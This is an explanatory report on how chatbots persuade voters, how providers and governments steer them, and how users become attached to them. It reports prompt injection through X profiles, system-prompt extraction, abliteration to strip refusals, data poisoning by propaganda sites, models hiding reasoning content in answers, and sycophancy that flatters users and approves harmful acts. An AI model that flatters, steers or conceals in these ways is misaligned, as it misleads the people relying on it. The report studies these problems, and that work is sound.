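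People who start out opposed tend to move most. In the 2026 experiments, 48% of those who initially disagreed with the AI's position ended up supporting it. This is partly because people who already agree have less room to move, since someone at 90 out of 100 can rise by only ten points. Still, *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes*, an experiment with 1,968 people, provides similar evidence. Chatbots may be better at making opponents doubt than at making supporters more extreme.

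### Do warnings help?

Williams-Ceci and colleagues warned some people that their writing assistant was biased before they used it and told others afterwards, but neither warning reduced the shift in opinion. In Fisher and colleagues' experiment, people who recognised the bias shifted their opinions just as much as those who didn't, though people who said they knew more about AI shifted slightly less.

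A warning aimed at people's party loyalty reduced persuasion more. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026), ChatGPT argued with 2,144 Americans about an economic belief that most academic economists reject, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves. Without a warning, agreement with the belief fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. It fell by 0.86 points, or 28% less, among people who had first read that ChatGPT was biased against their party and seen a picture of OpenAI's chief executive with a politician from the other side. These people also wrote more and argued back more.

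People could argue back at ChatGPT, which they can't do with autocomplete, and that may be why this warning worked and the one about the writing assistant didn't. But ChatGPT was defending the economists' consensus, so the people who resisted it were rejecting a correction. Politicians who dislike what a chatbot says could use the same kind of warning to discredit accurate answers.

### Could a provider change an election?

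Chatbots may move opinions less in real campaigns than in experiments. Researchers paid people to talk about politics, but outside an experiment someone has to start the conversation and keep it going. Real voters also hear from the other side, and if two campaigns use equally good chatbots, much of the effect could cancel out. Differences in how many people see a message also tend to matter more than differences in how persuasive it is, as the 2026 paper by Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledges.

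A provider doesn't have to get people to start talking to its chatbot, because millions already do every day. Rival messages may not cancel its influence if users get much of their information from the same service. The provider could also decide which positions its model will argue for, which would give it power over campaigns that rent the model, even if every campaign had equal access.

*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested whether an assistant that people already use can change their political views. The researchers built a general-purpose assistant and recruited 3,160 registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, who first used it for four weeks to get accustomed to it. For the next eight weeks, one group's assistant secretly argued against each person's view on universal basic income, a regular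 government payment to everyone. It did this at most once per conversation, and only when there was a natural opening. The researchers chose this policy because few people have firm views on it and it comes up easily in talk about jobs and money.

At the end, some of the people whose assistant had been neutral had one openly persuasive conversation about the same policy.

| | Eight weeks of hidden persuasion | One open conversation |
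|---|---|---|
| Change in opinion | 0.034 standard deviations | 0.36 standard deviations |
| Change in support for a $1,500 monthly payment | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |

The main obstacle was getting the subject into conversations. After five weeks, only a third of the group had seen any mention of basic income, although the researchers paid everyone to have at least ten conversations a week. The researchers then added economic news and suggested topics to everyone's home page, and the share rose to 60%. A provider could bring up politics more aggressively, but users would be more likely to notice, as they did when Grok mentioned South African politics in answers about baseball.

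A lack of openings explains only part of the difference. If the whole effect came from the 60% who saw a mention, it would average about 0.06 standard deviations among them, only a sixth of the effect of the open conversation. A passing remark is much less persuasive than a debate. The comparison also favours the open conversation somewhat, because the researchers measured its effect immediately. If that effect faded to 40% of its initial size within a month, as in Britain, about 0.14 standard deviations would remain, four times the effect of the hidden persuasion.

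Velez and colleagues conclude that a provider would have to persuade people openly to have a meaningful effect, and that open persuasion would be easier to regulate and more likely to drive users away. This is convincing for arguments slipped into conversations about something else, but less so for slanted answers to political questions that users raise, such as which candidate has the better housing plan. The provider wouldn't need to bring up politics in those cases, and the writing and budget experiments suggest that users may not notice the slant, or may be influenced even if they do. How much this could matter depends on how many voters ask such questions.

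The experiment concerned a policy and ended about five weeks before the November 2026 midterms, so it doesn't measure chatbots' effect on that election. But small effects can decide close races. If 40% of voters used the same chatbot and 1% of them switched from one candidate to the other, the margin between the two would change by 0.8 points. The one-point estimate is uncertain, with a plausible range from 1.6 points in the opposite direction to 3.7 points in the intended one.

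## Have companies or governments steered chatbots in practice?

Yes, although the proven cases are cruder than the steering in the experiments. Staff at Elon Musk's xAI have slanted its chatbot Grok through the system prompt, and Chinese law requires providers to censor their models. OpenAI and Google have built advertising businesses around their AI answers, but they label the advertisements, and there is no good evidence so far that payment changes the answers. Other slanted answers come from mistakes or training data, and outsiders may be unable to distinguish these from deliberate steering.

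### Grok's changing instructions

Grok replies to people in public on Musk's social network X, so its failures are unusually well documented. In February 2025, users got it to reveal its system prompt and found an instruction to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. One of xAI's founders said an employee had made the change without approval, and the company reversed it.

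On 14 May 2025, at about 3:15 in the morning Pacific time, somebody changed Grok's prompt again. For a few hours, Grok kept bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa, a false claim about violence against white people there. It did so even when a baseball podcast asked about a player's statistics, according to 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About 'White Genocide'?* (2025). SpaceDaily reported that Grok told another user its creators had instructed it to address the topic. Chatbots often invent explanations of their own behaviour, but xAI largely confirmed this one, announcing that an "unauthorized modification" had directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. Whoever made the change had bypassed the company's review process, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches* (2025).

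xAI didn't name the person. Musk had himself accused South African politicians of pushing for the genocide of white people, but nothing public shows that he ordered the change. The company promised to publish Grok's system prompts, tighten its reviews and set up a monitoring team that works around the clock. The Decoder (2025) points out that xAI had also blamed an unauthorised change in February. Two such changes in three months suggest weak internal controls, whoever was responsible.

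In the July episode, xAI changed Grok's instructions deliberately, but nobody seems to have wanted the result. xAI had told Grok not to avoid politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. On 8 July Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler", and xAI removed the instruction the same day, as reported in Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025). Patrick Hall, who teaches data ethics at George Washington University, said that models don't precisely understand their system prompts, and thought the changes had encouraged Grok to reproduce toxic content. xAI later blamed a different set of instructions, active for 16 hours, which had told Grok to match the tone of the posts it was answering.

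Grok 4 came out the same week, and users noticed that it searched for Musk's opinions before answering questions on subjects such as Israel and Gaza. xAI said the model had no opinion of its own but could identify its maker, so it looked up what the company or Musk thought. If that is right, a model can come to favour its owner's views without anyone telling it to. xAI changed the prompt to stop these searches.

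Musk has also steered Grok openly. In July 2025, Grok said misinformation was the biggest threat to Western civilisation. Musk called the answer idiotic and promised to fix it, and the next version named low birth rates instead. *The New York Times* used xAI's published prompts to ask successive versions of Grok 41 political questions. By 11 July, the answers to more than half the questions had moved to the right, while about a third had moved to the left.

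### Is a political lean evidence of steering?

Before the November 2026 midterms, the research studio Convovo used the interface for software developers to ask Grok 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol to name one candidate in each of almost 500 races, and told them not to hedge. The Ukrainian article *Грок обирає республіканців, а OpenAI обирає демократів* (Sizov, 2026) reports that Grok chose the Republican in 92% of its answers and GPT chose the Democrat in 97%. The consumer apps refused to choose, and OpenAI objected that the test didn't reflect what people experience in ChatGPT. Tapan Parikh, the Cornell professor who leads Convovo, later used simple tricks to get the apps to answer, and their choices largely matched the earlier results.

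Neither figure proves that a company wanted its model to favour a party. *Hidden Persuaders* (Potter, Lai and colleagues, 2024) found that all 18 models tested preferred the Democratic nominee for president, and that the preference was stronger in models with post-training than in the versions without it. Post-training therefore seems to strengthen the preference, but the people who rate answers could cause this without being told to.

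Web searches may explain much of Grok's lean. According to Begeek's *Une étude pointe les biais électoraux du chatbot d'Elon Musk* (2026), Grok refused to choose in 27 of 30 cases without web access. With access, it relied partly on conservative sources. A provider can influence which sources its model finds, but the model may also find them by chance or because of the way it usually searches. The researchers also noticed extra instructions, hidden from the user, in some of their requests to Grok. These instructions make deliberate steering harder to rule out but don't prove it.

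### Censorship in Chinese models

China's rules on generative AI, in force since August 2023, require providers to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content that undermines state power. A 2024 technical standard tests for this by requiring models to refuse at least 95% of a set of questions they should refuse, and at most 5% of a set they should answer. The 5% limit gives providers a reason to train models to give evasive answers as well as refusals. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) found both in its tests, and calls refusal "hard" censorship and evasion "soft" censorship.

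The political scientists Jennifer Pan and Xu Xu put 145 political questions to Chinese and American models. DeepSeek refused 36% of them and Baidu's Ernie Bot 32%, while OpenAI's GPT and Meta's Llama refused less than 3%.

A refusal could also reflect general caution about politics. *InfoOps Bench* (2026), a test of how readily models help with influence operations, tried to separate the two explanations. It tested 19 models on 50 well-founded claims critical of China, such as that its army violently suppressed the Tiananmen Square protests, and on harmless political claims. For ten models, compliance was less than 10 percentage points lower on the claims about China. Claude Opus 5 even complied more often on the claims about China (83%) than on the harmless ones (70%), so its refusals reflect general caution. The paper attributes part of the low compliance of two Chinese developers' models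 to political censorship.

Soft censorship is harder to count, but auditors had an unusual view of it in DeepSeek's R1 model because R1 writes out its reasoning before it answers. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) compared the reasoning with the final answers to 646 politically sensitive prompts. Sensitive material often appeared in the reasoning but was omitted from the answer or worded more mildly there.

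Anyone can download the weights of DeepSeek's models (the numbers that store what a model has learned) and run the models on their own computer. This avoids any filter the company applies to its online service, but not censorship it trained into the model. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* cites a 2025 study in which the censorship in DeepSeek's R1 model persisted across languages and carried over to other models trained on its outputs. A company outside China could therefore unknowingly pass the censorship on to its customers.

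Hobbyists try to remove such limits by "abliteration". They compare a model's internal activity on harmful and harmless requests, find the pattern that goes with refusing, and delete it. *Uncensored Is Not Unbiased* (2026) found that this removes refusals but leaves a bias about Taiwan that depends on whether the text is in traditional characters, which Taiwan uses, or simplified ones, which mainland China uses. The paper cites a benchmark on Taiwan's sovereignty in which the Chinese model Kimi K3 passed all ten questions in traditional characters but only one of the same questions in simplified characters. Abliteration would be expected to miss this bias, because it looks for the difference between harmful and harmless requests, and a slanted answer about Taiwan involves neither a harmful request nor a refusal.

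The bias about Taiwan may not be deliberate. Most text in simplified characters comes from the mainland, so a model could learn the mainland's position from it. The bias also isn't limited to Chinese companies' models. *Uncensored Is Not Unbiased* cites an earlier test in which 15 of 17 chat models changed their answers about the island's sovereignty depending on whether they were asked in Chinese or English.

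State media can influence foreign models in the same way. A team led by Hannah Waight and Eddie Yang found in 2025 that Chinese state propaganda was common in public collections of Chinese training text, and that commercial models had memorised distinctive phrases from it. When the team trained an open model further on this material, its answers about China's leaders and institutions became more favourable. The experiment shows that propaganda in training data can cause such a slant, but not how much of the slant in a commercial model comes from it. In such cases the government influences the model through the press, and the model's provider may not know.

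Governments might also use AI companions for propaganda. E-International Relations' *AI Companions and the Threat of Weaponized Synthetic Intimacy* describes a hypothetical Russian companion app that comforts its users while defending the war in Ukraine. The article gives no real example of such an app.

### The American order on "woke AI"

In July 2025 President Trump signed an order, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", that directs federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. The first, "truth-seeking", requires accurate answers that indicate any uncertainty. The second, "ideological neutrality", bars developers from deliberately building partisan judgments into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

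The order is partly a rule against hidden steering, since a company can comply by disclosing its system prompt or similar documents. It also puts government pressure on what models write, because it names diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of ideological dogma, and the agencies that pay for a model judge whether it is neutral.

Guidance from the White House budget office followed in December 2025 and gave agencies until March 2026 to update their purchasing rules. Sellers must supply documents such as a usage policy and a description of the model, and give users a way to report biased answers. In September 2025, two months after the "MechaHitler" posts, the government had agreed to offer Grok to federal agencies for 42 cents each.

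The order covers only models the government buys, but a provider that wants federal contracts may find it cheaper to train one model for everybody. It is hard to test whether the order has changed the answers the public gets, because providers alter many other things between versions.

### Advertisements next to the answers

Google brought advertisements to AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, on desktop computers in May 2025 and in eleven more countries by that December, according to Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026), in *Just Ask for a Table*. Qiu and Mei (2026), in *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention*, compared what the main companies had officially disclosed by May 2026:

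| Service | Paid advertisements | Other commitments and uses |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Below the answer, for free and Go users | Advertisements don't influence answers |
| Microsoft Copilot | Below the answer | Selection uses the whole conversation in a session |
| Google AI Overviews | Above, below and in some countries inside the overview | Selection uses Google's existing auctions |
| Meta AI | None disclosed in the chat | Chats may influence advertisements on Meta's other services |
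| Perplexity | None | Advertisers can't pay to appear among related products |
| Claude | None | No advertiser influence or unrequested product placement |

OpenAI announced its plans for advertisements in ChatGPT on 16 January 2026, as PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Advertising to More Markets After US Pilot* reports, and began the test in the United States on 9 February. According to its *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), OpenAI considers the user's chats and earlier reactions to advertisements when choosing which ones to show. It doesn't show advertisements to users who are, or seem to be, under 18, or near sensitive topics such as health and politics. Free users can turn advertisements off, but then get fewer messages a day.

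Advertisers on ChatGPT describe in ordinary language the conversations they want to appear in. One system writes ChatGPT's answer and a separate one chooses the advertisement, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026). The advertising system turns the conversation into search queries and also uses its own language model to interpret the chat and nominate candidate ads. The candidates then compete in what Qiu and Mei describe as a relevance-weighted, second-price auction.

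Such an auction usually multiplies each bid by a relevance score. Suppose someone asks for quick dinner recipes. A meal-kit company bids $2 per click and has a relevance of 0.9, for a total score of 1.8. A bank bids $4 with a relevance of 0.3, for a total of 1.2. The meal-kit company wins and pays $1.33 per click (1.2 / 0.9), just enough to match the bank's total. The chatbot's operator therefore has a financial reason to analyze the conversation well, even if advertisers never see it.

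An independent audit gives some support to OpenAI's claim of separation. According to Communicate Online's summary, *ChatGPT's first Ads reveal who is seeing them*, researchers ran more than 127,000 conversations from 91 simulated accounts and collected 3,602 advertisements. The advertisements were clearly separate from the answers, but accounts from poorer neighbourhoods got more of them. Each additional $1,000 of median household income multiplied the odds of an advertisement by 0.98, so a difference of $50,000 would cut the odds by almost two thirds. The researchers couldn't tell why, and don't claim that OpenAI targets poorer people on purpose.

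In a study reported by Search Engine Land, ChatGPT's answers cited only 3.63% of the companies that advertised next to them. That share would probably be higher if advertisers were buying a place in the answers. The finding is better evidence that the answers are independent than the visible separation between answers and ads, which doesn't prove independence. A stricter test would check whether ChatGPT recommends a company more often after the company starts advertising.

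Providers choose whether to maintain the separation, since models readily favor sponsors when a system prompt tells them to. Maier and colleagues gave ten open models a prompt that mentioned sponsoring airlines, and on average the models recommended a sponsored flight that cost about twice as much 46.9% of the time. In another test, the prompt told models to promote payday lenders, which offer small loans at very high interest. Two older OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o, promoted them in all 200 conversations with users in financial trouble.

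Advertising has since grown quickly. In October 2026, OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries* gave totals of 89 countries and more than 100,000 advertisers. The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries* put the number of advertisers at 20,000 in late August. Also in October, Google announced ads in ten more countries for AI Mode, its conversational search, and in answers to follow-up questions in the United States (Sood, 2026, *Google AI Mode is getting more ads*). American advertisers can't opt out of having their ads appear in these follow-up answers (Rijo, 2026, *Google AI Mode ads appear as deep as the fourth follow-up question*).

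Google is also testing formats that make advertisements harder to distinguish from answers. *Google Testing Text Link Ads In Google AI Mode* (Schwartz, 2026) describes one made up of text and links that look like a normal AI Mode answer, with the word "Sponsored" above it. Another apparent test, described in *Google AI Mode Testing Blending All Products With Sponsored Products*, put products under the headings "Sponsored" and "All products". Schwartz, who has reported on search engines for years, couldn't tell from the screenshots whether the second group was paid for too. Google has also begun to allow some pharmaceutical advertisements in AI Mode and AI Overviews, whereas OpenAI's test excluded health.

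### Planting propaganda for models to repeat

Outsiders who can't edit a provider's prompt can still publish pages for its model to read. The best-known suspected case is Pravda, a network of about 150 websites that republish pro-Russian material in many languages. It published an estimated 3.6 million articles in 2024 but has few human readers, so researchers suspect that the articles are meant for search engines and AI models.

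Estimates of its success differ widely. In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, tested ten chatbots on 15 false stories that the network had spread, and reported that the chatbots repeated the stories 33% of the time. Maxim Alyukov, Mykola Makhortykh and colleagues then tested four chatbots for a study in the *Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review*. Only 5% of the answers repeated disinformation and 8% referred to Pravda sites, often to debunk them.

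The gap comes partly from NewsGuard's questions, which included leading questions and requests to write up the false story. NewsGuard didn't publish its full list, so others couldn't repeat the test. Alyukov and colleagues think that chatbots cite Pravda mainly on subjects where reliable sources have published almost nothing, known as "data voids". Someone who asks about an invented scandal in a small town may get the Pravda version because there isn't another one. On this view, the network has little effect on answers about well-covered subjects such as the causes of the war, and the best remedy is for reliable sources to publish more on obscure ones.

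In 2026, BBC journalist Thomas Germain showed how easily one person can fill a data void. Nobody had written about which technology journalists were best at eating hot dogs until he posted an article on his own website ranking himself first. Within a day, ChatGPT and Google's AI were repeating the claim.

Other outsiders act on the model more directly, through prompt injection. In August 2026, text that users had put in their X profiles caused Grok to post offensive messages, some of them about its owner, Musk (IBTimes UK, 2026). Governments also use chatbots as writing tools. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes Russian accounts that used ChatGPT to promote a supposed community of experts in Israel, but the report isn't evidence that they changed what ChatGPT tells anyone else.

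### How the cases came to light

Users exposed the May 2025 change to Grok within hours because the answers were absurd. If the instruction had affected only questions about South Africa, the answers would have looked like an opinion, and the change might have lasted much longer. The February instruction became public because Grok repeated its prompt. Published prompts later let journalists trace changes in the political slant of its answers, but this method works only if the provider publishes all of its instructions.

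Audits exposed the censorship in Chinese models. The auditors knew which subjects to ask about and could download some of the models. It is harder to check whether a provider secretly favours a company, because auditors usually cannot download the model and have to guess which of thousands of brands to test.

Qiu and Mei's definition of commercial influence shows what else is missing. They define it as

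P(x | do(π), u, c) − P(x | do(∅), u, c)

The first term is the probability that the model recommends product x to user u in context c when somebody has intervened, for example with a hidden instruction. The second is the probability without the intervention. Outsiders can estimate the first, but only the provider can run the model without the intervention. Answers collected before a prompt change can stand in for the second term, but if the model was already slanted at release, there is no earlier version without the slant. *OpenAI's New Business Model*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, similarly points out in discussing advertising that users can't check whether training has tilted an answer towards a product.

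The known cases of steering are mostly clumsy, required by law or openly announced, because those are the kinds that people can find. They are therefore weak evidence about how often providers steer more carefully. Steering would be hardest to detect if a provider added a slight preference during post-training that appeared only in relevant answers to certain users. Users and auditors could miss it, and leaks might not reveal it.

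## How do people become attached to an AI system, and how many depend on it?

In the 1960s, some users of Joseph Weizenbaum's chatbot ELIZA felt that it understood them, although it only followed scripts. The philosophers Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever, whom Freire and colleagues cite, say this impression quickly disappears with ELIZA but not with a large language model. Only a small share of users seem to become dependent. OpenAI estimates that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users do. Researchers disagree about whether "attachment" and "addiction" are the right words for what happens to these users.

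### How attachment forms

Suppose a nurse asks a chatbot to help with a letter to her landlord. The chatbot calls itself "I", sounds friendly and may have a name and a voice. The provider adds many of these human-like cues on purpose. It could remove the name and voice, but fluent language alone would still give some impression of a mind.

The nurse explains that her money troubles began with her divorce. People often grow closer through such self-disclosure, and *From Reliance to Overreliance* (Nguyen, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites studies that found the same pattern with AI companions. The user decides what to disclose, but a provider can train its chatbot to ask personal questions. The chatbot's reply mentions the divorce and expresses sympathy, so the nurse feels listened to. Post-training largely determines how often a chatbot responds this way.

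If the provider chooses to store details from past chats, the chatbot can ask about the divorce again a week later, which makes separate chats feel like one relationship. The technology also makes the chatbot constantly available, so it can answer at four in the morning, when the nurse's friends are asleep, and discuss the divorce as often as the nurse wants. A provider could still limit this, for example by suggesting breaks.

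The chatbot also tells her that she handled the divorce well, whether or not she did. She feels better, and the relief makes her more likely to open the app the next time she is upset. With enough repetition this becomes a habit. Providers can strengthen the habit with notifications, or with tactics that discourage people from ending a conversation.

Human-like design may affect dependence less than one might expect. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave some people a deliberately expressive ChatGPT voice, and they became no more dependent than people who typed. However, in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) link a companion's social effects to how human-like its users consider it. Both findings can be true, because people may also attribute a mind to a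 chatbot that only writes text.

### Why training on approval leads to sycophancy

The validation in the nurse's case comes partly from training. During post-training, the provider trains a second model, called a reward model, to predict which answers human raters will prefer, and trains the chatbot to write answers that the reward model scores highly. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, show mathematically how this training can turn a slight preference for agreement into a strong habit.

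Suppose a user states a false belief. Before this training, the model agrees in 20% of its answers and corrects the user in 80%, so the odds of agreement are 0.25. Let p be the probability that raters prefer an agreeing answer to a correcting one. In the simplest case, where all agreeing answers get one score and all correcting answers another, training changes the odds to

odds after = odds before × (p / (1 − p))^β

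where β is how hard the training pushes towards high scores.

| Raters prefer the agreeing answer | Model agrees after weak training (β = 1) | Medium (β = 3) | Strong (β = 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% of the time | 14% | 7% | 3% |
| 50% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 60% | 27% | 46% | 65% |
| 70% | 37% | 76% | 95% |

Training a model on the judgments of raters who prefer agreement only 60% of the time can produce a model that agrees with a falsehood 65% of the time. The training amplifies a tendency the model already has, so it would not have this effect on a model that never agreed with the falsehood.

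Shapira and colleagues also tested public reward models on questions where the user had suggested a wrong answer or challenged a right one. On roughly 30% to 40% of the questions, answers that agreed with the user scored higher on average than correct ones. When the researchers generated several answers and kept the one with the highest score, sycophancy rose on those questions and fell on the others. Training on preferences can therefore make a model more sycophantic on some questions and less so on others.

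Raters may prefer answers that agree with the user because agreement feels supportive, or because they share the user's mistake. Shapira and colleagues therefore expect more sycophancy when users rate answers to their own questions. They haven't tested this, but users give this kind of rating when they click a thumbs-up button.

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to its training. The updated model validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions, and OpenAI began to withdraw it after three days. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the ratings and other changes had together weakened the training signal that kept sycophancy in check. Some expert testers had felt that the model was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and launched the update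 because the users who tried it beforehand liked it. The company later called this the wrong decision.

Sycophancy has causes other than training on people's approval. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 versions of small open models, from before post-training to release. Even before post-training, the models gave weight to a wrong claim in the question, and more weight if it came from a professor than from an unreliable source. At that stage they rarely abandoned a correct answer when the user objected, but every post-trained version did, including those trained only on example answers and not yet on anyone's preferences. A provider that stopped training on ratings would probably reduce sycophancy without eliminating it.

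### What sycophancy does to users

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026), published in *Science* in March 2026, is the main study of the effects on users. It first compared 11 models with people and found that the models' rate of affirming users' actions was 49 percentage points higher. On general requests for advice, people affirmed the user's action in 39% of cases and the models in about 87%. The least sycophantic model was still 38 points above the human figure, as The Decoder reports.

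The researchers also used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, choosing only posts where the forum had decided that they had. The models sided with the poster in 51% of cases. Choosing posts this way set the human figure at 0%, so the result shows how often models contradict a clear verdict, not how they compare with a typical friend. On descriptions of harmful acts, such as copying a former supervisor's signature onto a document, the models approved 47% of the time. The percentages for general advice and harmful acts count only answers that clearly approved or disapproved, which a typical model gave less than a third of the time.

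AI models often express approval in neutral-sounding language. When one user said they had spent two years pretending to their girlfriend that they were unemployed, a model replied that this seemed to come from "a genuine desire to understand the true dynamics of your relationship", according to Stanford's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice* (2026).

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined being the person at fault in a dispute and read a reply that took their side or criticised them. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their lives with a chatbot that did one or the other.

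| Effect of the sycophantic version compared with the critical one | Imagined disputes | Real conflict, live chat |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in being right | +62% and +43% | +25% |
| Willingness to apologise or make amends | −28% and −21% | −10% |

The effects were smaller for real conflicts, probably because people already had firm views about them. Participants trusted the sycophantic version 6% to 9% more and were 13% more willing to use it again. They rated both versions as equally objective, which suggests that they didn't recognise the flattery. Neither a warmer writing style nor being told that the reply came from an AI changed people's judgments about the dispute.

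The experiments had no neutral version because people tended to read neutral replies as approval, so part of the difference may come from criticism making people more apologetic rather than flattery making them stubborn. The word "dependence" in the paper's title goes beyond the evidence, since the researchers measured willingness to return after a single session. That willingness still gives providers a commercial reason to keep some sycophancy. Newer models may be better than those in the study, which included GPT-4o. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* describes GPT-5 as less sycophantic and better at avoiding unhealthy emotional reliance.

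### Does heavy use make people dependent?

Fang and colleagues, from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, asked 981 adults to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice or an expressive voice, and to discuss personal, impersonal or freely chosen topics. They used questionnaires to measure loneliness, contact with other people, compulsive use and emotional dependence, which meant needing the chatbot and feeling distressed without it.

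In a month-long study, participants who spent more time with ChatGPT each day ended up lonelier, more dependent on it and with less human contact, even after the researchers controlled for their starting levels. But participants chose how long to talk, so a bad month could have caused both the long conversations and the loneliness. Participants averaged just over five minutes a day, and the heaviest user averaged less than half an hour. After the first week, the average dependence score was 1.45 on a scale from 1 to 5.

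The March 2025 version of the randomised trial's paper reported that voice users were less dependent than text users, and that people given personal topics became slightly lonelier but less dependent. The abstract of a later version, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, reports no significant effects of the experimental conditions. The trial's main result is therefore the link between heavy use and worse outcomes, but participants were not randomly assigned to heavy use.

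Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025), from the same two organisations, studied ordinary use in *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*. They used automated classifiers to search more than 3 million conversations for emotional cues, such as asking for support or expressing affection. A small number of users produced a disproportionate share of these cues. In 4,076 survey responses, only a minority of users considered ChatGPT a friend, even among the heaviest users of its voice mode.

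The two studies disagree about voice. In ordinary use, most of the emotional cues were 3 to 10 times as common in voice conversations as in text. In the trial, which randomly assigned participants to voice or text, text conversations were more emotional. People who want an emotional conversation probably choose voice, while many text users are editing documents or writing code. Similar self-selection could explain why heavy users are lonelier.

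Following people over time can show whether loneliness or chatbot use comes first. In *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, published in *Psychological Science* in 2026, Dunnigan Folk and Elizabeth Dunn tracked more than 2,000 adults for a year. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*, the participants lived in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia and answered four surveys. People who used chatbots more for company later reported feeling more isolated on a single-question measure. On a broader measure of social connection, people who felt less connected later used chatbots more, but chatbot use did not predict feeling less connected later.

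Together these results could describe a vicious circle, in which lonely people turn to chatbots and become somewhat lonelier. The evidence that lonely people turn to chatbots is stronger, because the broader measure is more reliable than a single question. But that measure also changes slowly, so a year may be too short for it to show any harm. The study was exploratory and did not assign anyone to use a chatbot, so something else, such as losing a job, could have caused both changes.

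### How many people are affected?

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that 0.15% of users active in a given week, and 0.03% of messages, showed signs of "potentially heightened levels of emotional attachment" to ChatGPT. The estimate comes from OpenAI's analysis of its own traffic, not from the trial with MIT. OpenAI looks for exclusive attachment that comes at the expense of a person's relationships, well-being or obligations. It gave the same percentage for users who showed explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, which TechBriefly's *OpenAI reveals over 1 million users discuss suicide with ChatGPT weekly* (2025) translated into more than a million people. If the share for attachment has stayed the same, it would now be about 1.8 million of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users.

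The signs are so rare that small detection errors could distort the estimate. If the detector wrongly flagged just 7 of every 10,000 unaffected users, those errors alone would account for almost half of the 0.15%. OpenAI acknowledges that it has to accept some false alarms and that its numbers may change materially. The detector could also miss people who are dependent but never write anything that reveals it.

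Signs of dependence are much more common on companion apps. Nguyen and colleagues analysed 114 conversations donated for research by 110 adult users of the companion apps Character.AI and Replika. They distinguish reliance, which means turning to an AI for emotional support, from overreliance, which is compulsive or exclusive, or reduces the user's autonomy. Annotators looked for 14 behaviours related to overreliance and found at least one in 63.2% of the conversations. They found observable harm, such as distress caused by the chatbot, in 10.5%.

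The 63.2% figure does not measure the share of users who are dependent. The most widespread of the 14 behaviours was treating the AI as a genuine companion, for example by asking it for stories about its "life as a spy". Annotators recorded users sharing details of their private lives more times than any other behaviour. Only five conversations had a user say they didn't need to talk to anyone else, and only one showed compulsive returning. Five conversations contained 61% of the messages with such behaviours, so intense reliance was again concentrated in a few people.

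The harm figure also has a problem, because part of the overlap between overreliance and harm comes from the definitions. Nguyen and colleagues set out to keep reliance separate from its consequences, but their list of harms includes "dependency" and "attachment".

| Measure | Group | Share | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use chatbots for emotional support or advice | US teenagers | 12% | Survey cited by Nguyen and colleagues |
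| Have "serious conversations" with AI instead of people | US teenagers | Nearly one third | Survey cited by Cheng and colleagues |
| Signs of heightened attachment in a given week | ChatGPT users | 0.15% | OpenAI |
| At least one behaviour related to overreliance | Donated companion conversations | 63.2% | Nguyen and colleagues |

The 0.15% and 63.2% figures are compatible because they measure different things. OpenAI looked for a severe pattern among all ChatGPT users, including people who only want a recipe, while Nguyen and colleagues looked for mild signs among people who had chosen a companion app and agreed to share their chats. Neither study directly measured the share of companion users who find it hard to stop, which lies between the two figures.

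### Who benefits?

Brief conversations with a chatbot can relieve loneliness for a while, and some users credit an AI companion with reducing their suicidal thoughts. It is less clear whether daily use keeps helping. In a 2026 experiment, Ruo-Ning Li and colleagues compared a highly supportive chatbot with a randomly chosen human partner. The human did more to reduce loneliness over time, according to beSpacific's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*. But few lonely people have a stranger who will text them every day, so for many of them the realistic alternative to a chatbot is having no one to text. Loneliness also fell slightly during the trial by Fang and colleagues, but everyone in it used a chatbot, so something else, such as the season, could have caused the drop.

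Petrova (2026), in *Study finds AI companions boost mental health while damaging offline connections*, describes a study in which AI companions improved users' mental health but could damage their relationships with other people. Both effects were stronger when the companion appeared through augmented reality, which places a digital figure in the user's surroundings.

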